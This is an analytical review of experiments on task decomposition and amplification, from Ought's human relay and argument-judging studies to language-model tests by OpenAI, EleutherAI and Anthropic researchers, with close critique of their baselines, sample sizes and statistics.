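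Lack of time can't explain the failure of the 41-player chain, though. Together, its players had more than four times the 90 minutes that Goldhaber and Evans gave as the upper end for a lone player. This is the best evidence in the experiment that handing work from one player to the next can cause problems that more turns don't fix. A programmer working alone could have made the same mistake, but would have known the code and could have spent an hour looking for the bug. However, this is only one chain, and its players were strangers with little practice. Routinely testing each part might have caught the bug early.

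### The missing comparison

Goldhaber and Evans published a full account of Relay in July 2020. They concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than the usual way of solving such problems. They wrote "probably" because they had not rigorously compared relays with people working alone. The figure of 20 to 90 minutes was what they expected of their players, and nobody measured how many of the 40 problems the volunteers could solve without a relay.

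That gap matters because the volunteers varied widely in skill. According to Ought, some could not have solved the problems even without splitting them up, which made it harder to attribute the failures to decomposition. If half the volunteers could not solve a given problem in any amount of time, a low relay score might reflect their lack of skill.

Goldhaber later told a reader that the experiment had not been particularly informative about the larger question. The groups had found the problems hard, and he could not tell whether this was because of the problems chosen, the make-up of the teams or the software. He thought he had learned more about designing software and strategies for this kind of work. People came to disagree about whether such failures should still count against decomposition.

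A better experiment would have added two groups from the same pool of players, with the same total time. One group would work on each problem alone and without interruption. The other would also work alone, but in ten-minute sessions several days apart, with only their own notes to remind them. The difference between these two groups would show how much interruption hurt performance, and the difference between the second group and the relay would show how much more passing work to someone else hurt it. If the uninterrupted players also solved only four of 40 problems, the researchers would know that the problems were too hard or the time too short.

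### Trees of questions

Relay players could organise their work as they liked, but Ought's other experiments enforced a structure through a web application called Mosaic. A participant saw one question and could either answer it or ask subquestions, which went to other participants who didn't see the rest of the work. Those participants could ask subquestions of their own, so the questions formed a tree with the original at its root.

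In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, roughly 12 times as long. Participants finished only a few questions because the sessions lasted just an hour.

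These sessions had both a floor effect and a ceiling effect. The groups scored near zero because they ran out of time. But one person can normally answer an SAT question in a few minutes, so even with unlimited time the groups could hardly have done better than a lone reader. A lone reader with the same 90 seconds as each group member would have been a baseline that left more room for improvement. That reader would often fail, so the experiment could have shown whether many such people succeed together.

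Ought presented the sessions as "exploratory experiments" meant to improve its methods, not as a test. It judged that decomposition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the questions did not involve the hardest part of the problem.

Ought then became more optimistic about limiting how much text each participant could read and write, for example to 400 characters, because the 90-second limit had made people frantic. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit. Oracles directly answered the subquestions that everyone expected decomposition to handle, so the other participants could spend their time on those it might not handle.

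Oracles make it possible to finish a tree, but they make its result harder to interpret. If an answer depends on ten subquestions and a group gets each one right 95% of the time, the group would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. If oracles answered nine of them correctly, the success rate would be 95%. That rate fairly measures how well the group handles the remaining subquestion, but it greatly overstates how well the group would do on the whole task.

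### From doing the task to judging the answer

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and began asking them to judge answers that experts had already given. In Ought's simple example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, participants would decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to the question of which nouns the sentence contained.

The size of the trees was one reason for the change. After a few experiments, Ought had concluded that breaking down any interesting task takes an extremely large tree. Oracles could replace the easier branches, but somebody still had to choose which branches to examine. The natural choice was an opponent who wins by finding a place where decomposition fails, which makes the experiment close to a contest between two answers.

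Ought also expected judging to be easier than doing, just as checking a finished Sudoku takes much less effort than solving one. If experts or AI models can already produce good answers, there is little point in having a crowd reproduce them. Judgements are also more useful for training AI models than demonstrations of what to do, because they indicate which of two imperfect attempts is better.

The new experiments used the music reviews and the 650-character limit. The judge could ask the two experts up to six questions before choosing between their answers. Each question started a smaller copy of the experiment, in which both experts answered the question and a different judge, who could also ask questions, decided which answer was honest. A branch ended when a judge chose an answer without asking anything further.

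In a 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, gave an example based on an encyclopedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. The judge had to decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert said it had fundamental problems, while the other said it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both answers were plausible to a judge who had not read the article.

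By asking questions, the judge found the argument that the television programme *MythBusters* had built a boat out of pykrete. The next question was how strong this argument was, and one expert replied that other facts in the article refuted it. A later judge had to decide only whether the programme's makers had doubted that the method would work for a full-sized ship. One expert quoted a passage showing that they had, and the other quoted one about pykrete being bulletproof. The judge could then choose easily without knowing anything else about the project.

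### A tree with no answer

Judging answers also turned out to need large trees. If every judge used all six questions, three levels of subquestions would add 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 judgements to the original one. In one extreme case Ought described, 22 people had asked 42 subquestions and worked on 195 assignments over more than two months, and the first judge had still not chosen an answer.

This tree did not contribute to any estimate of accuracy, because the experiment measures whether the first judge picks the honest expert, and that judge had not picked anyone. The participants may have answered dozens of smaller questions correctly, but those answers were only steps towards the first judge's choice.

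Unfinished trees also distort the score for the finished ones. If a researcher starts 50 trees, 20 finish and the first judge is right in 16 of those, the accuracy among finished trees is 80%. Counting every unfinished tree as a mistake lowers it to 32%, and treating the unfinished trees as coin flips gives 62%. The true figure could be anywhere from 32% to 92%, depending on how the unfinished trees would have ended. Because that range includes 50%, the researcher could not tell whether the method is better than guessing.

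The 80% is probably too high, because the finished trees are unlikely to be typical. A tree finishes soonest when its judges can decide without asking much, so the finished trees will tend to contain the questions that needed the least decomposition. The 32% mostly measures how quickly people work. If only a handful of trees finish before the money runs out, that way of counting puts the score near zero whether the judges are good or bad, which is the same floor effect as in Relay.

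Paying for more work would have been expensive. If each tree took 195 ten-minute assignments, the 80 trees needed to detect a rise from 60% to 80% would take 2,600 hours. Ought's participants worked a little over 150 hours a week in total, so this would have occupied all of them for about four months. Most trees were presumably smaller than the one with 195 assignments, but that one was unfinished too.

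### Following a single branch

Ought's solution was a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The honest expert and the malicious expert agreed to explore just one path down the tree and deferred to each other's answers everywhere else. With three questions per judge and three levels of subquestions, this reduces the number of judgements from 40 to four.

This rule changes what the experiment tests. A full tree tests whether people who each see a small piece can together settle everything the answer depends on, while with a single branch they only have to settle the point that the experts chose to contest, and they take the rest as given. This is close to debate, in which two opponents argue down a single path instead of examining every claim.

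How well a result from one branch applies to the whole tree depends on how well the malicious expert chooses that branch. If the expert knows which point is most likely to fool the judges and steers the game there, judges who still choose correctly would probably have done so on the other branches too. A weaker expert may miss the point where the honest side is most vulnerable, which would make the judges look more reliable than they are. Nobody knows how close the malicious experts in these experiments came to the best possible deception.

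No expert can predict where careless mistakes will occur, so an experiment that follows a single branch will miss most of them. If judges make such mistakes at random on 5% of their decisions, a full tree of 40 judgements will contain two on average, and a path of four will contain 0.2. Not every mistake changes the final answer, but a full tree has many more opportunities for one that does.

Ought found that even skilled participants made such mistakes, and it began looking into giving the same piece of work to several people and taking a vote. If each judge is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 97% of the time. Over a path of four judgements, the chance of getting every one right rises from 66% to 89%. Using three judges triples the number of assignments, which is manageable for a single path but would make a full tree even harder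 to finish.

Even with smaller trees, it was unclear whether participants knew how to use them. Ought had hoped that people would develop good strategies for asking questions on their own once they had clear rules and feedback. Instead, participants tried many strategies that worked only for music reviews or for the particular rules of the game. Other strategies were more general, such as splitting each answer into separate claims and demanding evidence for each, but none seemed sufficient alone. A judge's wrong choice could therefore mean that the question was impossible to break down, or that nobody had yet found a good way to do it.

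In his 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller had hoped for "relatively conclusive evidence" within about a year on whether the method could work for limited sets of questions. In October, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, even for reading comprehension. It had also changed the experiments often, sometimes from week to week, which made it hard to pool their results into one larger sample. Stuhlmüller defended the frequent changes in an online discussion. He wrote that the purpose so far had been to get feedback on the set-up, and that it would have been a mistake to stop at any point and scale up what they had.

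Ought then decided to have its own staff devise the strategies and test them in small steps, starting with trees one layer deep. Its next study (Ought, 2020) used argument trees with at most two layers, which participants could finish and researchers could score.

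## 2020: judging arguments one step at a time

In January 2020, William Saunders and colleagues at Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Ought's earlier trees kept growing because judges could always ask another question. This time, experts wrote the whole argument in advance, with at most two layers, and judges only had to check it. The design resembles Factored Justification, a strategy that Saunders had suggested for the 2019 game and that appears in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019).

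### One claim in five steps

An expert read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert or another critic on his website, then wrote a "root claim" about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. Even if it was false, the expert had to argue for it, using subclaims backed by quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttal quotes meant to undermine each step.

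One root claim, in simplified form, was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer described its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban.

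This tree has five steps. In four, judges saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals and estimated, from 0% to 100%, how likely it was to be true. In the fifth, judges saw the root claim, the four subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. The judges did not see the review, and Ought tried to keep them from seeing other steps of the same tree.

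The researchers combined the estimates for each step by taking a fixed percentile, and the step passed if that value was above a threshold. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%, so a step with those estimates would fail a 50% threshold. The root claim counted as true only if every step passed.

The claim about the banned film was false. The reviewer was glad to see the film's artistic view of history spread, not its politics. The subclaims never established what the reviewer was glad about, but the judges didn't notice. The second expert couldn't point this out, because a rebuttal had to be a quote from the review.

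### The results

Ought made 51 trees, each in three versions. Judges at depth 0 saw only the root claim, judges at depth 1 saw it with supporting and rebutting quotes, and judges at depth 2 judged the steps of the full tree. The main analysis covers the 49 trees that had at least four judgments on every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Judges made 2,722 judgments on these trees, 1,552 of them on the 207 steps at depth 2.

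The researchers cared most about not accepting false claims. They therefore looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%. The first three rows of this table show the settings they chose for each depth, and the last three show other settings they tried at depth 2.

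| Version | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, fitted | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1, fitted | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2, fitted | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Depth 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Depth 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Depth 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The fitted depth-2 method accepted 11 root claims, 10 of them true, and rejected the other 14 true claims. It judged 34 of the 49 claims correctly, compared with the 25 it would have got right by rejecting every claim.

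The baseline left room for a gain of about 50 percentage points, so the modest result must have causes other than a ceiling effect. At depth 0, the median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When participants had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly (39%). Chance alone would produce a result at least that far from 50% about one time in six, so this is best read as guessing.

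Judges at depth 0 saw no evidence, so beating their accuracy shows only that quotes chosen by informed experts are useful, even alongside rebuttals. Comparing depths 1 and 2 is closer to a test of decomposition, because it shows whether dividing the argument into more steps helps. The experiment had no group that read the whole tree, as a judge in a debate normally would, so it couldn't show how much accuracy the judges lost by seeing only one step.

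### Too few trees to compare the depths

Accuracy was 65% at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2. With two separate groups of 49 trees, a study can reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 23 to 27 points, depending on the approximation used. The same claims appeared at both depths, so a paired analysis could reliably detect somewhat smaller differences, down to about 18 points if the two depths disagreed on 20% of the claims.

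Even the 4-point gap is uncertain, because the depth-1 figure comes from all 51 trees (33 correct) and the depth-2 figure from 49 (34 correct). Without the two extra trees, the gap could be anywhere from 2 to 6 points, depending on whether the judges got them right. Ought wrote that its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

Judges at depth 2 also sometimes saw more text. Those who evaluated a root claim could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while every judge at depth 1 had 200 characters of each. Some of the extra characters were uninformative standard wording. The extra text is another reason not to credit depth 2's small lead to decomposition, though it can't explain why the lead was so small.

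### Settings chosen after seeing the data

The researchers chose the percentile and threshold after collecting the judgments. They had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but the experiment had changed too much for that threshold to be useful. Choosing the settings that look best on a small sample usually makes a method look better than it is, because some settings will fit that sample by chance.

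Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this bias using a depression screening questionnaire. Across all 44,503 people in their data, the best cutoff was a score of 8. They drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and found the best cutoff in each. These cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21 and overstated sensitivity, the medical term for recall, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. In samples of 1,000 people, the bias fell to 1.8 points. A cutoff of 8, fixed in advance, gave almost unbiased results at every sample size.

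Ought had only 49 trees and fitted two numbers instead of one. The 6.4 points don't carry over directly, because only about ten people in each sample of 100 had depression, while about half of Ought's claims were true. But even with the uninformative judgments at depth 0, the same procedure found a setting with perfect precision, which accepted only two claims, both true, and had an accuracy of 55%. That may be a fairer comparison for the 69% at depth 2 than 50%. The 14-point gap between the two versions is not statistically significant if they are treated as separate groups.

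Accuracy at the other depth-2 settings in the table ranges from 55% to 67%. The 67% comes from a setting very close to the fitted one, so it provides little independent support. Ought mapped accuracy over all the possible settings and found that few gave high values. Choosing the settings on half of the trees and measuring accuracy on the other half would have reduced the bias, but with only about 25 trees in each half, the estimate would have been very imprecise.

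### Judges who disagreed

Judges often gave very different estimates for the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and most average estimates were above 50% even for claims the experts had written to be false. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but no false claim was obviously false to everyone.

This helps explain the odd fitted setting at depth 2. With seven or eight judgments on a step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgment. An average tree had about 32 judgments, so a root claim was accepted only if hardly any of them fell below 23%. In effect, one sceptical judge could reject the whole argument. This rule protects against false claims when most judges are too trusting, but it also rejects many true ones. If each judgment in a true tree had an independent 2.7% chance of falling below the threshold, only 42% of true claims would pass, which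 matches the recall that Ought reported.

The rule was also stricter for some trees than others. Some steps had exactly four judgments and others had more, and each extra judgment was another chance for the step to fail. Ought acknowledged that it had not controlled the number of judgments per step.

A more recent experiment with a language model suggests that unreliable judgments of single steps can cancel the benefit of decomposition. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims, and people marked the evidence for each subclaim and whether the subclaim was true. When the model judged whole rumours, its balanced accuracy, which weights true and false rumours equally, was 60.7%. With the subclaims, matching evidence and the correct verdict on each subclaim, it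 reached 65.6%. Without the verdicts it scored 62.2%, and it did worse on the paper's other main measure than when it judged whole rumours.

The 65.6% is an upper bound because no real system would have the correct verdicts. When Akhter and colleagues replaced them with a model's own verdicts and repeated all the evidence after every subclaim, balanced accuracy fell to 44%, worse than guessing. Ought's trees arranged the evidence better, because experts had matched quotes to each subclaim, but its judges' verdicts were far from reliable.

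### Why the method got claims wrong

The researchers examined the errors at one setting, the 25th percentile with a 50% threshold. They counted 21, one more than the accuracy in the table implies. In 9 cases the method accepted a false claim, and in 12 it rejected a true one.

Of the 9 false claims that passed, 8 had missing evidence that judges overlooked, and 8 had steps that were too complex. In another simplified example, the root claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. Ought explained that the review makes the characters' age clear in several places, but that the evidence was hard to fit into a short rebuttal quote.

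The quotes come from Vishnevetsky's review of *The East* (2013), which contains a possible rebuttal. Doc is described as the group's "team medic" in one passage and as "a Stanford-trained former aid worker" in another. Together the passages take up fewer than 100 characters, within the 200-character limit. A judge would still have had to connect them and infer that the rest of the group was probably not in high school either. An expert could have made the point more easily if allowed to write "one of them has already been to university". Some of these failures therefore come from the rule that only quotes could serve as rebuttals, so they are weak evidence about decomposition in general.

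For 6 of the 12 rejected true claims, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review described a woman's miserable day in a way that made the film sound good, but no single sentence praised it. Cutting such a paragraph into short quotes can destroy the evidence. Ought expected larger trees to help, but this experiment could not test that. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and chose the quotes contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 rejections.

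The researchers also identified eight ambiguous root claims, including five rejected claims whose truth was unclear and three accepted ones that were not necessarily false. If these were the only doubtful claims, and an excellent judge matched the experts' answers on half of them, the best attainable accuracy would be about 92%, still 23 points above the fitted score. The true ceiling could be lower, because the researchers looked for ambiguity only among the errors.

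For the same reason, the eight claims can't be dropped from the results. Dropping them would raise accuracy at this setting from 57% to 68%, but only because the judges had misclassified all eight. A fair correction would require other people to review all 49 root claims without knowing how the judges had classified them.

### What the experiment supports

The best evidence that the judges could detect bad arguments comes from the weakest step in each tree. In 9 of the 25 trees with false root claims, the 25th percentile of the judgments on at least one step was below 25%. This was true of only 1 of the 24 trees with true root claims. If the researchers had chosen these cutoffs in advance, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. They hadn't, so the evidence is weaker than a 1% result would normally be, but it supports Ought's main conclusion that the method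 can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones.

The experiment doesn't show that two layers are better than one, or that the method would work on other claims. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments, with instructions to choose claims that suited a two-layer tree. The claims also stayed close to the text, because small trees can't support a long chain of inference. Ought reasonably took the ambiguous results as a sign that it hadn't happened to choose convenient claims, but this doesn't show that the claims were representative.

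The results are also weak evidence against decomposition. The judges were inconsistent, many steps were still complex, the experts made mistakes, and the study was too small to detect even a fairly large advantage for deeper trees.

### The remedies Ought proposed

Ought published a long list of flaws and ways to fix them. It recommended preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data) because it had chosen the settings after collecting the data and had changed the judges' instructions slightly during the experiment. It also wanted to write root claims independently of the trees, have several people check those claims, test whether experts were worse at arguing for false claims, and give judges at every depth the same amount of text. A larger pool of participants would also help, since many had judged several steps of the same tree. Ought had excluded judgments from people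 who said this had influenced them.

To reduce disagreement between judges, Ought suggested clearer instructions and simpler tasks, such as arguments about arithmetic. Arithmetic would remove nearly all doubt about the correct answers, but the problems would have to be too long for one judge to work out. Otherwise, the baseline would rise from chance to the ceiling.

None of these changes would make 49 trees enough. If the two depths disagreed on 20% of claims, detecting a 5-point advantage for depth 2 would take about 630 trees. At 32 judgments per tree, that is about 20,000 depth-2 judgments, roughly 13 times as many as Ought collected.

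Ought also wanted deeper trees, which might make a difference between depths easier to see. It hoped to show that a tree with five layers could settle more claims than a tree with two. But requiring every step to pass rejects more true claims as trees grow. Adding a third layer with the same average number of branches would give a tree about 14 steps and 108 judgments. With the same 2.7% chance of a stray low judgment, only about 5% of true claims would pass, compared with 42% at depth 2. Deeper trees would need steps simple enough to make stray judgments much rarer, or a rule that doesn't let a single judge reject a claim.

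Ought's research moved on to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant. The researcher Wei Dai later wrote in a comment on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results "do not seem very conclusive". He found no newer update and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had discussed.

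## From 2018: decomposition and amplification experiments with models

A model can answer thousands of questions at little cost, so experiments with models avoid the unfinished trees and small samples of Ought's experiments. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification this way in 2018. They trained a model on puzzles with exact answers, and a hand-written program (the decomposer) replaced the human expert.

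### How the training works

One of their five tasks used a permutation, a rule for reordering a list of up to 64 items. A question might be where an item ends up after the rule is applied 20 times. The decomposer asks the model where the item ends up after 10 applications, then where an item in that position ends up after 10 more. The decomposer can look up the effect of a single application itself. The other tasks included finding the shortest path between two points in a network and working out the value of a variable defined by a chain of other variables.

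Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

1. The decomposer takes a question, puts subquestions to the current model and combines the answers. The researchers record each of its decisions.
2. A second model learns to imitate those decisions.
3. The imitator takes over the decomposer's role and answers many more questions with the first model's help.
4. The first model learns to give the resulting answers directly, without subquestions.

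At first the model answers at random, so the decomposer gets only the easiest questions right, such as those about two or three applications of the rule. Once the model has learned these, the decomposer can use it to answer questions about 4 to 7 applications, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

Mistakes can build up. A question about 32 applications ultimately depends on 16 answers about two applications. If the model got each of those right 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 right only 85% of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy was slightly lower at each new level than at the one below, but the loss was small enough for training to continue.

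### Matching a model that sees the answers

For comparison, the researchers also trained a model directly on the correct answers (supervised learning). Amplification solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown" and needed about twice as much computation per question. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer per task, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. If a human expert had to supply the training data, needing so much less of it would matter far more than the extra computation. However, the researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more examples of decomposition.

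Once a baseline model trained on correct answers has mastered a task, amplification can at best match it. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), describes the goal as "to match supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it". Medical researchers call a study with this kind of aim a non-inferiority trial, and they decide beforehand how much worse the new treatment may be. Christiano and colleagues stated no such margin and aimed for amplification to learn "almost" as quickly as supervised learning.

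When amplification and direct training both eventually solve every task, an experiment can compare how much data, computation and expert time they needed, but it can't show that amplification solves problems that direct training cannot, because the test contains no such problems. In this case, the researchers needed tasks with known answers to train the comparison model and score the results, and those answers also made direct training possible.

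A baseline model trained only on the decomposer's unaided answers would have left plenty of headroom. In the permutation task, a fifth of the questions involved two or three applications, so this model would have been trained on correct answers to only about a fifth of them. Unless it generalised from those, amplification could have beaten it by up to 80 percentage points. The paper didn't include this condition, but its results strongly suggest a large gain, since the amplified model also learned the harder questions. The results support the claim that a weak supervisor with a good way of splitting problems can train a model to do things the supervisor can't do alone.

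The study was mainly meant to show that this kind of training is stable and efficient, even though the model learns from answers that depend on its own changing abilities. It left open whether decomposition could beat direct training. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, proposed investigating that question with high-school mathematics.

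### Three readings of one arithmetic test

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, studied the opposite case, tasks that a model could hardly do without help. It used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, without further training. The problems were nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, and depth was the number of layers of nesting.

In both conditions, GPT-3 first received ten solved examples. In the direct condition, these showed only the problem and its answer, and GPT-3 had to answer immediately. In the step-by-step condition, the examples showed every stage of the calculation, and GPT-3 wrote out its own stages.

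| Depth | Direct | Step by step | Gain in percentage points | Ratio of scores | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.40% | 66.35% | 51 | 4.3 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 4.40% | 39.45% | 35 | 9.0 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 1.60% | 17.20% | 16 | 10.8 | 2.55 |

Decomposition appears to help less as problems get harder when the gain is measured in percentage points, but more when it is measured as a ratio. On the log-odds scale, which does not compress near 0%, the gain is about the same at every depth. The scores are all multiples of 0.05%, which would fit a test of 2,000 problems per depth. If so, chance could easily explain the small differences in the last column.

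The right measure depends on the use. At depth 3, GPT-3 still gets 83% of the problems wrong, so someone who needs a reliable calculator gains little. But someone who can check the answers and wants to collect correct ones for training would get nearly 11 times as many from the same number of problems.

The gain in percentage points is also smallest where there is the most headroom, so a low baseline does not guarantee a large gain. At depth 3, the direct score could have risen by more than 98 points, but it rose by 16.

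The step-by-step condition also gave GPT-3 more computation, because a language model does some calculation for every piece of text it processes. To check whether this explained the gain, EleutherAI added blank spaces to the direct problems until they were as long as the worked solutions. Scores fell slightly, to 13.90%, 2.75% and 1.45%. Extra length alone did not help, so the content of the steps mattered.

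This experiment shows the value of working in steps, which is only one part of dividing a task among separate workers. It does not strictly test factored cognition, because GPT-3 saw the whole problem throughout.

### How errors grow with depth

A step-by-step answer is normally right only if every step is right. If GPT-3 had handled each layer of nesting as reliably as the first, its score would have fallen from 66% to 44% and then to 29%. The actual scores were 39% and 17%, so either the later layers were harder than the first, or the longer expressions made every step less reliable.

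At depth 1, 4.5% of the answers were malformed, meaning they had the wrong number of steps or a step that a computer couldn't read, often because of a missing bracket. This rose to about 26% at depth 2 and 46% at depth 3. Some of the decline therefore came from difficulty copying long expressions. Better examples or a tool for handling brackets might have reduced this difficulty.

EleutherAI also measured the share of steps that were mistaken, which rose with depth from 34% to 59% and then to 80%. It took this as a sign that individual steps had become too complex for the model. But the mistakes must have come in clusters. A depth-2 problem takes at least two steps, and if each independently had a 59% chance of being wrong, GPT-3 would have got both right only 17% of the time, well below its score of 39%. Perhaps the mistakes clustered because later steps that inherited a wrong number were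 counted too. If so, the share would rise with depth even if the steps got no harder.

A second task was closer to true factored cognition. It used functions defined in terms of one another, so finding one value required two values of a simpler function, each of which might require two more. GPT-3 handled these smaller problems in separate queries.

| Depth | Direct | With separate queries |
|---|---|---|
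| 1 | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The log-odds difference is about 2.3 at each of the first two depths. At depth 3 it has no finite value because the direct score is zero. The last row is informative only if the number of problems was large enough. With 1,000 problems, it would mean nine correct answers against none, a statistically significant difference. With 100, it would mean about one correct answer, too few to tell whether separate queries had helped.

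The prompt may have contributed to these low scores. In the example EleutherAI published, all five demonstrations of how to combine answers contain a wrong number. One gives the value of a function as 5 but then uses the correct value, 44, in the calculation. If the test prompts contained similar mistakes, the scores understate how well GPT-3 could have done with separate queries.

EleutherAI also tried MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems with five possible answers each. GPT-3 scored 21.8% with no examples, 20.8% with five examples and a single step, and 22.5% with five examples and two steps. Guessing would score 20%. This is a floor effect. GPT-3 could not solve the problems under any condition, so the scores provide almost no evidence about whether splitting them up helps. EleutherAI suspected that the worked solutions left out difficult steps, such as recognising that a problem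 called for multiplying speed by time.

### Ought's return to decomposition

Ought took up decomposition again while building its research assistant, Elicit. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to improve programs that call a language model several times. A developer runs a simple program, finds the step that causes most of the failures, improves that step, for example by splitting it further, and runs the program again.

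They applied this to questions about scientific papers. The baseline was the program Elicit already used, which picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and had a version of GPT-3 answer from it. Three of the tasks concerned medical trials: deciding whether a trial used a placebo, describing the placebo, and reporting how well participants in each group had followed the treatment. The fourth used QASPER, a collection of questions about papers on natural language processing.

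| Task | Answers tested | Baseline | Final program | Gain in points | Headroom below 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% | 27 | 29 |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% | 40 | 75 |
| Did participants follow the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% | 17 | 47 |
| QASPER | 100 | 38% | 69% | 31 | 62 |

These gains are large, but some look less impressive next to simpler alternatives. On the first task, Reppert and colleagues also wrote a short rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label". It scored 94%, which left only 6 points of headroom. The final program got 47 of the 48 papers right and the keyword rule got 45, so the test could not show whether an elaborate program was better than a simple search. On the second task, though, the rule scored only 10%.

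The baseline was itself a two-step decomposition. The closest condition to no decomposition put the paper straight into the prompt, and it scored 69% on the first placebo task and 30% on the second. On the second task, it produced 6 correct descriptions out of 20, compared with 13 for the final program. Under the same statistical test that gives the paper's significant result against the baseline, a difference this large would arise by chance 5.6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. An analysis that matched the answers paper by paper might have been more sensitive.

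For the third task, the floor is unusually high. In 79 of the 135 groups, the paper gave no information about whether participants had followed the treatment. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, better than the baseline. The final program beat that trivial strategy by about 11 points, compared with 17 points over the baseline. Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that several answers came from the same trial or paper, so the evidence for a gain was also somewhat weaker than their calculation implied.

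It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from decomposition. On QASPER, choosing relevant paragraphs more carefully raised the score from 38% to 55%, and adding examples of good answers raised it to 69%. Neither change split the question into smaller ones. Adding further steps sometimes lowered the score. On the third task, it fell from 61% to 54% after the addition of a step that discarded less useful paragraphs.

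### Decomposition against step-by-step reasoning

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison. They tested one model from the AI company Anthropic on 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests, using several kinds of prompt. In factored decomposition, the model split a question into subquestions, answered each without seeing the original question or the other subquestions, and then combined the answers. In chain of thought, it reasoned through the whole question step by step. In a compromise between the two, it wrote and answered subquestions in one continuous text.

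| Method | Average accuracy | Headroom below 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 72.8% | 27.2 |
| Direct answer, with examples | 79.7% | 20.3 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 18.2 |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 14.4 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 14.0 |

Factored decomposition scored 9.0 points higher than direct answering without examples, but only 2.1 points higher than direct answering with examples. The second comparison is fairer because the decomposition prompt also contained examples. Factored decomposition scored 4.2 points lower than chain of thought.

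The loss is better established than the smaller gain. A test of 1,200 questions can reliably detect a difference of about 3.1 points if the two methods disagree on 15% of questions. The 2.1-point gain is below that, while the 4.2-point loss would be significant even if the answers came from two separate sets of questions. Chain of thought still left 14 points of headroom, so a ceiling doesn't explain the loss. The researchers noticed that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

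The effect of factored decomposition also varied by test. Compared with direct answers with examples, it scored 6.0 points higher on HotpotQA and 4.0 higher on StrategyQA, which both contain questions that require several facts. It scored 0.6 points higher on TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions, and 2.3 lower on OpenBookQA, which is about elementary science. OpenBookQA had the highest baseline, at 88%, but with 300 questions the loss could easily be due to chance.

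Radhakrishnan and colleagues mainly studied faithfulness rather than accuracy. A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In one experiment, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. The final answer changed for 9.6% of questions with chain of thought and 33.6% with factored decomposition. The model evidently relied more on its subanswers than on its chain of thought, which helps someone checking them but also makes a wrong subanswer more damaging.

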